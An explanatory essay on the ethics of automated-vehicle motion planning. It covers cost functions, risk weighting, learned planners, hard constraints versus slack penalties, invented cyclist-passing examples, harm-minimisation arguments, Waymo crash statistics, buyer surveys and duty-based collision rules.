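# How Automated Vehicles Should Choose Manoeuvres: Duties, Rights and Fairness Alongside Optimisation

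## How an automated vehicle chooses a manoeuvre

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Some need a human driver to watch the road and take over when necessary, while others, such as the driverless taxis in parts of some cities, have nobody at the wheel. In both cases the software must choose the vehicle's next movement many times a second, a choice that human drivers make mostly by habit. The choice affects people outside the vehicle as well as inside it. Giving a cyclist extra room may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic, and approaching a junction more slowly lengthens the passenger's journey.

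Much of the research on the ethics of these choices has dealt with versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless somebody diverts it towards one. Such choices are rare in traffic. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have neglected everyday dilemmas, such as whether to move briefly into the opposite lane to overtake a cyclist.

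People disagree about how an automated vehicle should choose a manoeuvre. Some want it to minimise total harm. Others want duties, rights or a fair division of risk among road users to limit what it may do. Still others would defer to traffic law or public judgement. Engineers have to build whichever view prevails into the planner, the software that generates candidate trajectories and selects one. A trajectory is a planned path with speeds along it, usually covering the next few seconds.

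### One planning cycle

Suppose an automated car has caught up with a cyclist on a two-lane road. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, in which separate modules work in sequence. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) take measurements, and a localisation module matches them to a map to find the car's position. A perception module identifies the cyclist, the drivable road and an oncoming car, and estimates each road user's position and speed. A prediction module forecasts their movements over the next several seconds. A planning module then selects a trajectory, and a controller turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

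Prediction can be crude or elaborate. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, test a rule-based planner that assumes all other road users will keep a constant velocity for four seconds. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a neural network to predict each road user's most likely path and a bell-shaped spread of possible positions around it. Their planner uses that spread and the vehicles' shapes to calculate the probability of a collision on any trajectory it might take.

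Next, the planner generates candidate trajectories. The rule-based planner that Distelzweig and colleagues test generates 15 at various target speeds, scores each for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, and executes the best. It cannot change lanes, so when it is behind a slow cyclist, its candidates never include a pass in the opposite lane, and no scoring rule can select an option that the generator left out. It is worse still if the generator produces no valid candidate. *Waypoints Matter* (2026), a study of planners that sample their candidates, rates generator settings and gives 70 per cent of the weight to how reliably a setting yields at least one valid trajectory, on the ground that frequent failure to do so is unsafe however good the other candidates are.

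Geisslinger and colleagues sort candidate trajectories into four levels before scoring them. From lowest to highest, the levels are trajectories the car physically could not drive, those that lead to a collision, those that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and valid ones. The planner scores only the candidates on the highest level available and picks the one that scores best. If there are valid trajectories, the score covers risk, comfort and mobility, meaning quick progress to the destination. Otherwise, it covers only risk.

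The car then carries out only the beginning of the trajectory the planner selected. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) uses a common type of planner that computes a whole trajectory at every time step, applies the first control action, and starts again with new information. Overtaking therefore involves many small choices in sequence. If the oncoming car is faster than predicted, the planner can abandon the pass at the next time step, provided there is still room to drop back.

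### Risk

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm, calculated for each road user. Geisslinger and colleagues rate harm from 0 (nobody is hurt) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). A 2 per cent chance of a collision with harm 0.5 gives a risk of 0.01.

Probability is mainly a technical estimate, but harm calls for more judgement. Geisslinger and colleagues measure harm by the probability of a serious injury, using a model fitted to American crash records. The main input is the sudden change in velocity that a crash forces on each party, which equals the other party's share of the combined mass multiplied by the speed at which the two come together. If a 1,500 kg car runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. The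 model uses separate equations for people inside vehicles and for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, who have no protective shell. The researchers deliberately left out age, gender and property damage.

Risk varies along a trajectory, and the chance of hitting a cyclist at one instant is not independent of the chance an instant later. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore use the highest risk at any point as the risk of the whole trajectory. They do not aim for zero risk, because a vehicle that refused all risk would hardly move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

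### The cost function and its weights

A cost function is a formula that gives each trajectory a number, and the planner prefers the lowest. A simple one has four terms:

cost = (a × path error) + (b × steering effort) + (c × delay) + (d × risk)

Path error measures how far the car strays from its intended line. Engineers commonly add up the squares of this distance at several points in time, so that one large deviation counts for more than several small ones. Steering effort is calculated the same way from changes in the steering angle. Delay is time lost, and risk is the sum of the risks to everybody involved. The letters a to d are the weights.

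The car's driving depends on the ratios between the weights. Raising b makes the car tolerate some drift from its line rather than steer sharply to correct it. Raising c makes the planner accept gaps in traffic that it previously rejected, and raising d makes the car hang back. The ratio of c to d sets how much extra risk the planner will accept to save one second.

The choice of terms matters too. The path planner that Suryana and colleagues use adds up path length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles and a penalty for entering areas that traffic rules prohibit. Whoever sets the weights on these four terms decides how much clearance a shorter path is worth, even if they don't see that as an ethical question. Geisslinger and colleagues weighted their ethical principles equally in their simulations, but only as an example, and would leave the real values to social consensus.

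Designers must also choose whose risk the risk term counts. Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that minimises path error plus weighted risk, and tested it with the automated car's own risk, the risk to other road users, and the average of the two. In one simulated left turn at a T-junction, the car turned before the other traffic arrived when it counted only its own risk, but stopped to let a car through under either of the other settings. Across 683 simulated scenarios, switching from the car's own risk to the average raised the car's risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered that of other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. These percentages may not carry over to real streets, because the researchers set by hand how uncertain other road users were about the car's next move. The change in the car's behaviour at the junction is easier to trust, because only the risk term had changed.

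### Planners that learn their trade-offs

Many newer vehicles have no cost function that an engineer could read. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe an industry shift towards end-to-end learning, in which a neural network takes in sensor data and directly outputs steering and acceleration commands. Training commonly begins with imitation learning, in which the network learns to reproduce what competent human drivers did. It is then trained on difficult situations, many of them simulated, through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

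A network trained by imitation learns how much room to give a cyclist from the drivers in its data, without anyone specifying the distance. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, regards this as a strength. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports a post in which he wrote that self-driving cars are "constantly subject to mini-trolley problems", such as whether to steer round a puddle using an empty oncoming lane, and that training on human data teaches them human values. But driving records show what people did, including when they were late or distracted, and this can differ from what the same people would defend. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that imitation tends to reproduce human biases.

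Imitation also works poorly in situations that the training data rarely cover. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two training methods for the same planner in a scenario where the car starts close to the edge of the road. The version trained by imitation steered back too little and drifted off the road, while the version trained in simulation slowed down and recovered. Human drivers seldom get into that position, so records of their driving contain few examples of how to recover.

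Reinforcement learning also uses weights, in a reward function. This is roughly a cost function with the sign reversed, except that it acts during training and shapes the network. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives its reward function in full. The networks learned by driving among copies of themselves on a simulated map of Tartu, in Estonia. Reaching a waypoint on the route added 0.25 to a vehicle's reward. Hitting another vehicle subtracted C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is speed in metres per second and C is a weight that the researchers drew at random between 0 and 1 for each vehicle. At 10 metres per second and the maximum C, a collision cancelled the reward from eight waypoints. With C at 0.1, it subtracted less than a single waypoint added, and the vehicle could carry on afterwards. The vehicles drove accordingly, and in 49 per cent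 of collisions at least one had a C below 0.1, although random draws would put such a vehicle in only about 19 per cent of pairs.

Omissions from a reward function can matter as much as its contents. Sisask and colleagues did not penalise crossing a stop line, because their map did not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. In tests, the network often drove through stop signs. The researchers watched 117 of these violations. In 62 per cent, the car had no other vehicle to deal with, but in 14 per cent it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. They did penalise running red lights, but only when the car crossed a line across the entry lane. In about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had gone round this line through the oncoming lane.

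The weights can also remain adjustable after training. Distelzweig and colleagues feed them to the network as an input, so that one trained network can drive aggressively, normally or cautiously. The network crashed most often on the aggressive setting. On the cautious setting, it crashed no less often than on the normal one and gave a rougher ride, because the low speed limit and large following distance forced constant adjustments. *CounterPlay* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which a cautious reward profile led to fewer at-fault collisions than an aggressive one, but also fewer completed trips.

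A vehicle can also combine learned and hand-written parts. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's taxis generate trajectories with a learned model, trained partly through rewards and penalties in simulation, and check them with a separate layer of onboard software. Such a check could include a criterion that engineers cannot find in the network.

### Where an ethical criterion can enter

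A duty, right or fairness requirement can enter a planner in four main ways. It can be a cost term, such as an extra weight on the cyclist's risk. It can be a constraint, which a trajectory must meet to be eligible, whatever its cost. Engineers often soften a constraint with a slack variable, which lets the planner break it for a large penalty when no trajectory satisfies all constraints. It can be a criterion in a ranking (lexicographic order), where the planner compares trajectories on the most important criterion first and uses the next only to break ties. Or it can be a training signal, such as a reward, a penalty or a selection of good examples.

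Suryana and colleagues use constraints in their cyclist example. They score the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 for each of three parties. The policymaker's score falls as the car moves further over the centre line, the cyclist's falls when the car comes too near or follows closely for too long, and the driver's falls with time spent stuck behind the cyclist. If any score drops below a set minimum, the system triggers a new plan. High scores for the other two parties therefore cannot make up for a low score for the driver, as they could in an average.

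Philosophers and engineers draw on four families of criteria. Consequence-based criteria judge a trajectory by its expected outcomes, and consequence-based optimisation selects the trajectory whose expected outcomes have the best total score. Duty-based criteria are rules about what the vehicle may do to others, for example that it must not endanger a cyclist to save time, and such a rule is not just another quantity to weigh. Rights-based criteria start from the claims of the people affected, meaning what each person can demand of the vehicle, such as not being put in danger for others' convenience. Fairness criteria concern how risk is distributed among people, so they can count against a trajectory with a low total risk if one person bears most of it.

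Each family corresponds only loosely to one mechanism, with consequences treated as costs and duties as constraints. Geisslinger and colleagues, for example, write fairness into their cost function as weighted terms, alongside a term for overall risk.

### A worked case: passing a cyclist

This example and its numbers are invented. A car with one passenger follows a cyclist while another car approaches from the opposite direction. The planner can pass the cyclist closely within the lane, pass widely by crossing the centre line, or wait behind for 20 seconds. Path error and steering effort are the same for all three options, so they don't affect the choice. Risks are in millionths, each with a weight of 1, and each second of delay adds a penalty of 0.5.

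| Option | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Oncoming driver's risk | Delay cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Wide pass | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Wait | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 13 |

The close pass beats waiting by one point. Waiting carries a quarter of the close pass's total risk and loses only because of the delay. If the designers lower the penalty for each second of delay from 0.5 to 0.4, waiting's total penalty falls to 11 and the car stays behind the cyclist. The two options tie at 0.45. A gap in the traffic three seconds earlier would also make the car wait, since a 17-second wait has a total penalty of 11.5 at the original rate. The choice is just as sensitive to the weight on the cyclist's risk. Waiting has the lowest total penalty once the planner counts that risk at more than about 1.11 times everyone else's.

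The case is simplified in that it treats the twenty-second delay as a whole. Most planners look only a few seconds ahead, so a working planner would instead penalise lost progress in each planning cycle.

In the emergency version, the cyclist falls in front of the car and the car can no longer wait. It can brake in its lane or swerve across the centre line. The risks keep the same proportions but are a thousand times greater. The table shows the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm, with the resulting risk in thousandths.

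| Option | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.02 × 0.05 = 1 | 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 | 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 | 12 |
| Swerve | 0.01 × 0.6 = 6 | 0.004 × 0.5 = 2 | 0.01 × 0.6 = 6 | 14 |

Braking has the lower total, and it leaves the cyclist with ten of the twelve units of risk. Multiplying likelihood by harm also loses some information. When the car brakes, the passenger and the oncoming driver have equal risks, although the passenger is twice as likely to be in a collision and would suffer half the harm. Delay plays no part here, so changing the weight given to time cannot change the result. Swerving would have the lower total only if the planner weighted the cyclist's risk at more than 1.25 times everyone else's.

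## The case for minimising total harm

In the emergency case, the total risk is 0.012 if the car brakes and 0.014 if it swerves, so a car that minimises total harm would brake. Over a thousand such emergencies, always braking would cause about 12 units of harm and always swerving about 14, where one unit is the worst injury on the scale.

The argument for choosing the manoeuvre with the least total harm starts from equality. A broken spine is as bad for the oncoming driver as for the cyclist, and a planner that gives everyone's risk the same weight favours nobody. A designer who prefers swerving accepts two more units of harm per thousand emergencies, and the people who suffer that harm can ask why. Telling them that the car followed a rule is a poor answer unless they too have reason to want what the rule achieves.

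Self-interest is another argument for minimising total harm. Most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians or cyclists. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three people in the emergency would face an average risk of 4 thousandths if the car brakes and about 4.7 thousandths if it swerves. The argument is less persuasive to a person who cycles everywhere and never rides in an automated car, because their risk is 10 thousandths if the car brakes and 2 thousandths if it swerves.

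Supporters can add that governments already run roads this way. Highway authorities decide which junctions to rebuild by comparing the deaths they expect to prevent with the cost. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation valued a prevented death at $9.4 million and an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30, which makes one life worth about 707,000 hours. These figures are meant for deciding how to spend money on reducing small risks to unknown people, and they don't justify killing someone for $9.4 million. But they can be used to check the everyday version of the worked case, where the car passed the cyclist closely because the designers had set the penalty for each second of delay at 0.5. At the department's rates, the passenger's 20 seconds are worth about 7 cents, while avoiding the 9 millionths of risk by waiting is worth about $85, if a harm of 1 means death. The car should wait. Waiting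 would still be narrowly better if the real risks were a thousand times smaller than the invented ones, at least when no other drivers are queuing behind it.

### From unavoidable crashes to risk management

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, offered an early engineering version of this view. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), he argues that even a car with perfect sensors and almost no reaction time will sometimes crash. For example, a distracted lorry driver may come up from behind while the car is waiting at a red light, surrounded by other cars. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, meaning that the vehicle will crash whatever it does next. Careful planning makes such states rarer but cannot rule them out in traffic. A loaded lorry travelling at 100 km/h needs eight seconds to stop, as Goodall notes in *Machine Ethics and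 Automated Vehicles* (2014), and nobody can reliably predict the movements of nearby vehicles for that long.

A human driver in this position reacts on the spot. An automated car reacts according to logic that somebody wrote months or years earlier, which is why Goodall treats the reaction as a moral decision. In his main example, a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for its own occupants. It can hit the bus head-on, which is a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash if the bus driver corrects in time and otherwise causes a severe one. Goodall suggests a simple cost function for each trajectory X:

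f(X) = Σ s(x) × P(x | X)

Here x is a possible outcome, s(x) is its severity and P(x | X) is its probability if the car takes trajectory X. If the head-on crash is half as severe as the crash that follows a failed squeeze, squeezing past scores better only when the bus has more than a 50% chance of correcting its course. Goodall thinks estimating the probabilities is the hardest technical problem and assigning the severities is the hardest moral one, because someone has to rate death, injury and property damage on a single scale.

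The same calculation can be used to manage risk when no crash is imminent. Goodall points out that crossing the centre line to pass a cyclist already involves deciding how much risk to accept and who should bear it. A patent that Google obtained in 2015 applies the method to a car stuck behind a lorry that hides the traffic light. Changing lanes would give the car a better view, but with a small risk of hitting something in its blind spot, so the planner weighs the value of the information against that risk.

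Goodall proposed introducing ethics into vehicles in three phases:

- Phase 1 uses explicit rules that minimise overall damage. Developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists would agree on them openly, partly to stop carmakers from quietly favouring their own customers. The rules would include preferring injury to death and property damage to injury, and protecting vulnerable road users foremost. A numerical safety measure would decide where the rules are silent. If the rules conflict or the right action is unclear, the car brakes and evades.
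- Phase 2 adds machine learning. People would score the outcomes of real and simulated crashes, without the time pressure of an actual crash, and a neural network would learn from their scores. The Phase 1 rules would remain as boundaries.
- Phase 3 requires the system to explain its decisions in ordinary language, so that engineers can find and correct faulty reasoning.

The rule about vulnerable road users does not fit easily with the rest of Phase 1. Goodall doesn't say whether "foremost" means that the cyclist's safety always comes first or only that it gets some extra weight. In the first case, the car in the emergency must swerve, even though this raises total harm. In the second, the car still brakes as long as that weight stays below 1.25.

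Goodall had wider doubts, and concluded that "there is no obvious way to effectively encode complex human morals in software". Rules are incomplete, and computers follow them literally. A car that must never injure anyone might not brake hard because braking could give its passengers whiplash. It is also difficult to decide which kinds of damage to count. If repair bills count, the car will aim for the cheaper of two vehicles. If the chance of death counts, age and sex become relevant, because a 70-year-old driver is about three times as likely to die in a given crash as a 20-year-old. Counting it would also favour hitting a motorcyclist who wears a helmet over one who doesn't. A neural network that learns from people doesn't need all this written down, but it may pick up drivers' instinct to save themselves, and a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own passengers inside it. Goodall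 therefore supported minimising harm only provisionally, as the part that engineers could build in 2014, with people free to inspect and revise it.

### Whose harm, and over how much traffic

"Minimise harm" can mean at least three things. A car might minimise harm to its own occupants, minimise harm to everyone in the encounter, or follow the policy that causes the least harm across all traffic over the years. People often defend one of these with evidence for another.

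| What the car minimises | Passing the cyclist, ignoring delay | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Occupants' risk | Close pass (1, against 2 for waiting and 6 for a wide pass) | Brake (1 against 6) |
| Everyone's risk in the encounter | Wait (3, against 12 for a close pass and 14 for a wide pass) | Brake (12 against 14) |
| Harm across all traffic | Depends on the policy's wider effects | Depends on the policy's wider effects |

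In the emergency, a car designed to protect only its occupants and a car designed to protect everyone would both brake, so braking is little evidence of which design a car has. The two designs lead to different actions behind the cyclist, where a car designed to protect only its passenger squeezes past and leaves the cyclist with ten times the passenger's risk. This is hard to justify as equal concern, and Goodall's call for open standards was aimed at such cars.

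Minimising harm can mean choosing the least harmful manoeuvre in each encounter or the policy that causes the least harm overall. Philosophers distinguish act consequentialism, which assesses each choice by its outcome, from rule consequentialism, which assesses general rules by the results of everyone following them. A rule can cause more harm than an alternative in some encounters and still cause less in total.

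Errors in estimation are one reason to use a fixed rule to brake. If the chance of hitting the cyclist while braking were 2.4 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the two options would tie at 14. A car that decided case by case would therefore sometimes swerve because a prediction made in a fraction of a second was wrong by half a percentage point. The rule avoids those mistakes, but it also makes the car brake when swerving would have been better. Whether the rule reduces harm overall is an empirical question, and someone who wants the least harm should accept the answer even if it favours the rule.

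Another reason to give cars fixed duties is how other people react to them. Cyclists and drivers can anticipate a car that always behaves the same way. Goodall also argues that safety requires cars to behave in ways the public finds acceptable, because people who don't trust them won't use them. A supporter of minimising total harm could therefore endorse a duty not to endanger cyclists for the sake of speed, purely because it reduces injuries. This supporter would drop the duty if a study showed that it increased deaths, whereas someone who thinks cyclists have a right to it would not.

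### The safety record

The speed at which automated cars replace human drivers matters more when harm is counted across all road traffic. Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon, makes this case in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. When a power cut darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at junctions and made the news, though none crashed. On an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers, and Slotkin argues that demanding perfection from machines lets such deaths continue.

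Waymo publishes the main figures behind this argument. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82 per cent fewer, or about 841 fewer crashes over that distance. They were also involved in 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death.

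Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. It then raises human drivers' injury-crash rate, because police never hear about an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 per cent, so the adjustment accounts for only a part of the reduction.

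The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reports a similar result in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its staff read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles. That rate was 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same places, and the rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. The results varied by city, with 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

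Both comparisons have gaps. The taxis often travel empty, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes, so there are fewer people aboard to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82 per cent. Neither comparison covers freeways. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California barred the taxis from freeways in November 2026, after three of them entered a construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, warns that the software keeps changing, so past miles may be weak evidence about the current car. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a reliable comparison.

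An average for the whole fleet also doesn't show who bears the remaining risk. Goodall cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's warning that society might reject a fall in total deaths if more cyclists died. Reassuringly, Waymo reports 86 per cent fewer injury crashes with cyclists and 93 per cent fewer with pedestrians. But people in other vehicles seem to have gained less than people in the taxis. Crashes that set off an airbag in the taxi itself fell by 95 per cent, from 1.06 to 0.05 per million miles. Subtracting these from the figures for airbags in any vehicle leaves the crashes in which only another vehicle's airbag went off, which fell by about 56 per cent, from roughly 0.55 to 0.24 per million miles.

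Much of the difference probably comes from rear-end collisions, in which the airbag usually goes off in the car behind. These collisions make up about half of the taxis' remaining injury crashes but only about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. Consistent with this, *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, reports in its abstract that driverless vehicles were unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash. But the data cannot show how the harm is divided, because Waymo counts crashes and the worst injury in each, so a crash that injures four people counts the same as a crash that injures one.

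The record is strong evidence for putting these taxis on city streets in place of average human drivers, but much weaker evidence about what their planners should minimise. It compares one company's whole system, including its sensors, remote staff and cautious speeds, with people who may be drunk or tired. A fleet whose planner was programmed to follow strict duties might have done as well.

### Would people buy such a car?

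If adopting automated vehicles saves lives, minimising total harm means taking buyers' preferences into account. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of those preferences, with 1,928 American participants. The researchers recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each.

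In the opening survey, of 182 people, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Support depended on how many people the sacrifice would save. In another survey, of 451 people, only 23 per cent approved when it would save a single pedestrian. The researchers then asked 259 people to imagine riding with a relative and to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each type of car. The median rating was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. Another 267 people divided 100 points among algorithms. The one that killed its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but 33 as one to buy.

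Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone gains if others buy the harm-minimising car, but each person would rather not buy one. Governments could require such cars, but the 376 people asked about legal enforcement opposed it on average. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. The researchers warned that a mandate might lead to more deaths by delaying adoption than it prevented in crashes.

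These answers date from 2015, when nobody could buy such cars, and later results are mixed. A commentary on *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* objected that the scenarios gave people only partial information and that the purchase questions did not fully capture willingness to buy. In experiments for Martin's University of Huddersfield thesis, people did want to buy and ride in the car they judged moral. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* summarises work by Frank and colleagues, who asked people to take the point of view of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Those in the passenger's position were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, but most of them still chose to sacrifice the passenger. The market has also changed. Waymo's customers, who hail a car instead of buying one, take more than half a million rides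 a week, according to company figures in Sataua's article.

The warning about delay still deserves attention, because slightly lower adoption can outweigh the benefit of a better rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automated cars do half of all driving and cause 20 per cent as much harm per mile as human drivers. Total harm is then 60 per cent of what it would be with only human drivers. Now suppose a stricter harm-minimising rule lowers the 20 per cent to 19, but puts off enough customers to reduce the automated share of driving from 50 to 49 per cent. Total harm then rises to 60.3 per cent.

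The same arithmetic can favour cars that protect their passengers at pedestrians' expense. Such a car might cause 21 per cent as much harm per mile as a human driver. If its popularity raised the automated share of miles to 51 per cent, total harm would fall to 59.7 per cent of what it would be if humans drove every mile. Anyone who wants to minimise total harm would then have to approve of the car, and would have to tell an injured pedestrian that it gave her less protection because that helped to sell more cars.

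## Duties as limits and ranked rules

Many people would reject a car that gives pedestrians less protection so that it sells better, whatever its effect on total deaths. They think a pedestrian's safety limits what a manufacturer may do, even in a good cause. Philosophers call such duty-based views deontological. A planner can treat such a limit as a constraint instead of a cost.

J. Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton, engineers at Stanford University, set out this parallel between ethics and control theory. A planner that minimises a cost function acts like a consequentialist, because at every time step it looks for the action with the best expected result. A planner with a constraint against hitting pedestrians first discards every trajectory that would hit one, then compares the costs of the rest. Savings in time or comfort therefore cannot justify a discarded trajectory, and the car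 will steer violently if that is the only way to miss a pedestrian.

Gerdes and Thornton thought a car needs both costs and constraints. Smoothness and travel time come in degrees, so they suit a cost function, while avoiding collisions with people seemed to them to call for a constraint.

### Why a very large weight is a poor substitute

An engineer could instead keep everything in the cost function and multiply the cyclist's risk by 1,000. In the everyday version of the worked case, the function would then give 1,012 for waiting, 2,012 for the wide pass and 10,002 for the close pass. The car would wait, which a duty to protect the cyclist would also require.

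But the planner would still trade safety against delay. It would cross the centre line if it expected to wait more than 2,020 seconds, or about 34 minutes. With a weight of 10 instead of 1,000, the threshold would be 40 seconds. The weight also determines how much risk the planner would impose on other people to protect the cyclist. At 1,000, it would add almost 1,000 units of risk to the oncoming driver to spare the cyclist one unit, which few defenders of duties would want.

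Gerdes and Thornton add a mathematical reason. When some costs are orders of magnitude larger than others, the problem becomes poorly conditioned, so a small change in the inputs can change the answer a lot. The steering commands may then become erratic or extreme. At a weight of 1,000, an error of 0.01 millionths in the cyclist's estimated risk moves the cost by 10 points, as much as the 20-second delay. Gerdes and Thornton compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so great. In both cases, one enormous stake outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is.

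### When no trajectory meets every constraint

Constraints have the opposite weakness. If every candidate manoeuvre breaks at least one, the planner has nothing left to choose from, yet the car still has to do something. Engineers call such a problem infeasible. This can happen in an emergency, but also when a parked lorry blocks the lane beside a solid centre line.

The usual remedy is a slack variable. Suppose a constraint requires the car to stay at least 1.5 metres from a cyclist. The engineer replaces it with

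distance + s ≥ 1.5

where s is the shortfall in metres and cannot be negative, and adds a penalty of w × s to the cost, with a very large w. If the car can keep 1.5 metres away, s is zero and the penalty vanishes. If it can't, the planner looks for the smallest shortfall. Engineers can give several constraints an order of importance by giving the more important ones a larger w.

The car follows its duties until they conflict, and then it weighs them. Gerdes and Thornton accepted this as a hybrid of the two ethical traditions. But the duties are then no longer absolute limits in the dilemmas that most worry people, where the result depends on the penalties an engineer chose.

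The form of the penalty also affects whether the planner meets a constraint exactly. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, compare a penalty proportional to s with one proportional to s². If w is large enough, the proportional penalty makes the planner meet the constraint exactly whenever it can. The squared penalty barely penalises very small violations. With w at 100 million, it is only 1 for a shortfall of a tenth of a millimetre, but 10,000 for a centimetre. They chose the squared version because their software solved it more reliably, and accepted that the car would sometimes break a rule slightly when it did not have to.

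### Ordered rules against collisions

To decide which constraints a car should have, Gerdes and Thornton started from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A car could follow this only if it could predict injuries, and its sensors may not show how a pedestrian is standing or whether a cyclist is wearing a helmet. Gerdes and Thornton therefore replaced harm with collisions:

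1. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding the vehicle means hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.
3. It should not hit any other object, unless avoiding the object means hitting a person or vehicle.

These rules require the car only to recognise types of object. They also drop Asimov's clause about inaction, so the car has no duty to enter a crash between other people. Gerdes and Thornton conceded that the results would not always be best, since the car would cause expensive damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. They expected collisions to be rare enough for society to accept this in return for clear rules.

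Gerdes and Thornton considered adding obedience to traffic law as a fourth rule, but human drivers do not treat traffic law as absolute. People roll through stop signs and cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked van. Gerdes and Thornton suggested treating most traffic rules as costs instead, and compared the two approaches in a simulation of a two-lane road with a shoulder. An obstacle blocked the car's lane, and the car could brake, pass on the left through the oncoming lane, or pass on the right along the shoulder.

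When both lane boundaries were hard constraints, the car stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there, leaving its passenger stuck and other drivers with a longer obstacle to get round. When the engineers softened the left boundary, as they might where overtaking is legal, the car used the oncoming lane to pass the obstacle, which the collision constraint allowed only if the lane was clear. Where poor visibility made overtaking dangerous, they kept the left boundary hard and softened the right one, and the car used the shoulder.

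In *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*, Thornton, Pan and colleagues (2017) developed this approach for model predictive control, a common method that replans at every time step. In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) reports tests with a real vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. She also used virtue ethics, which starts from good character, to set the relative weights of path tracking, obstacle avoidance and traffic law. Gerdes and Thornton had earlier given the example of an automated ambulance that leaves pedestrians extra room because its job is to do no harm.

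### A duty not to cause a crash

No driver can be sure of obeying a rule against all collisions. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on every side, cannot stop one of them from hitting it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, point out that a car forbidden to enter such situations would never leave the car park. They propose a narrower duty, under which the car must never cause a crash and must allow for other people's reasonable mistakes.

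Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a model based on an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, the branch of law that deals with wrongs such as negligence. A careful driver makes reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do, and the model expresses those assumptions as numbers. It has five basic rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

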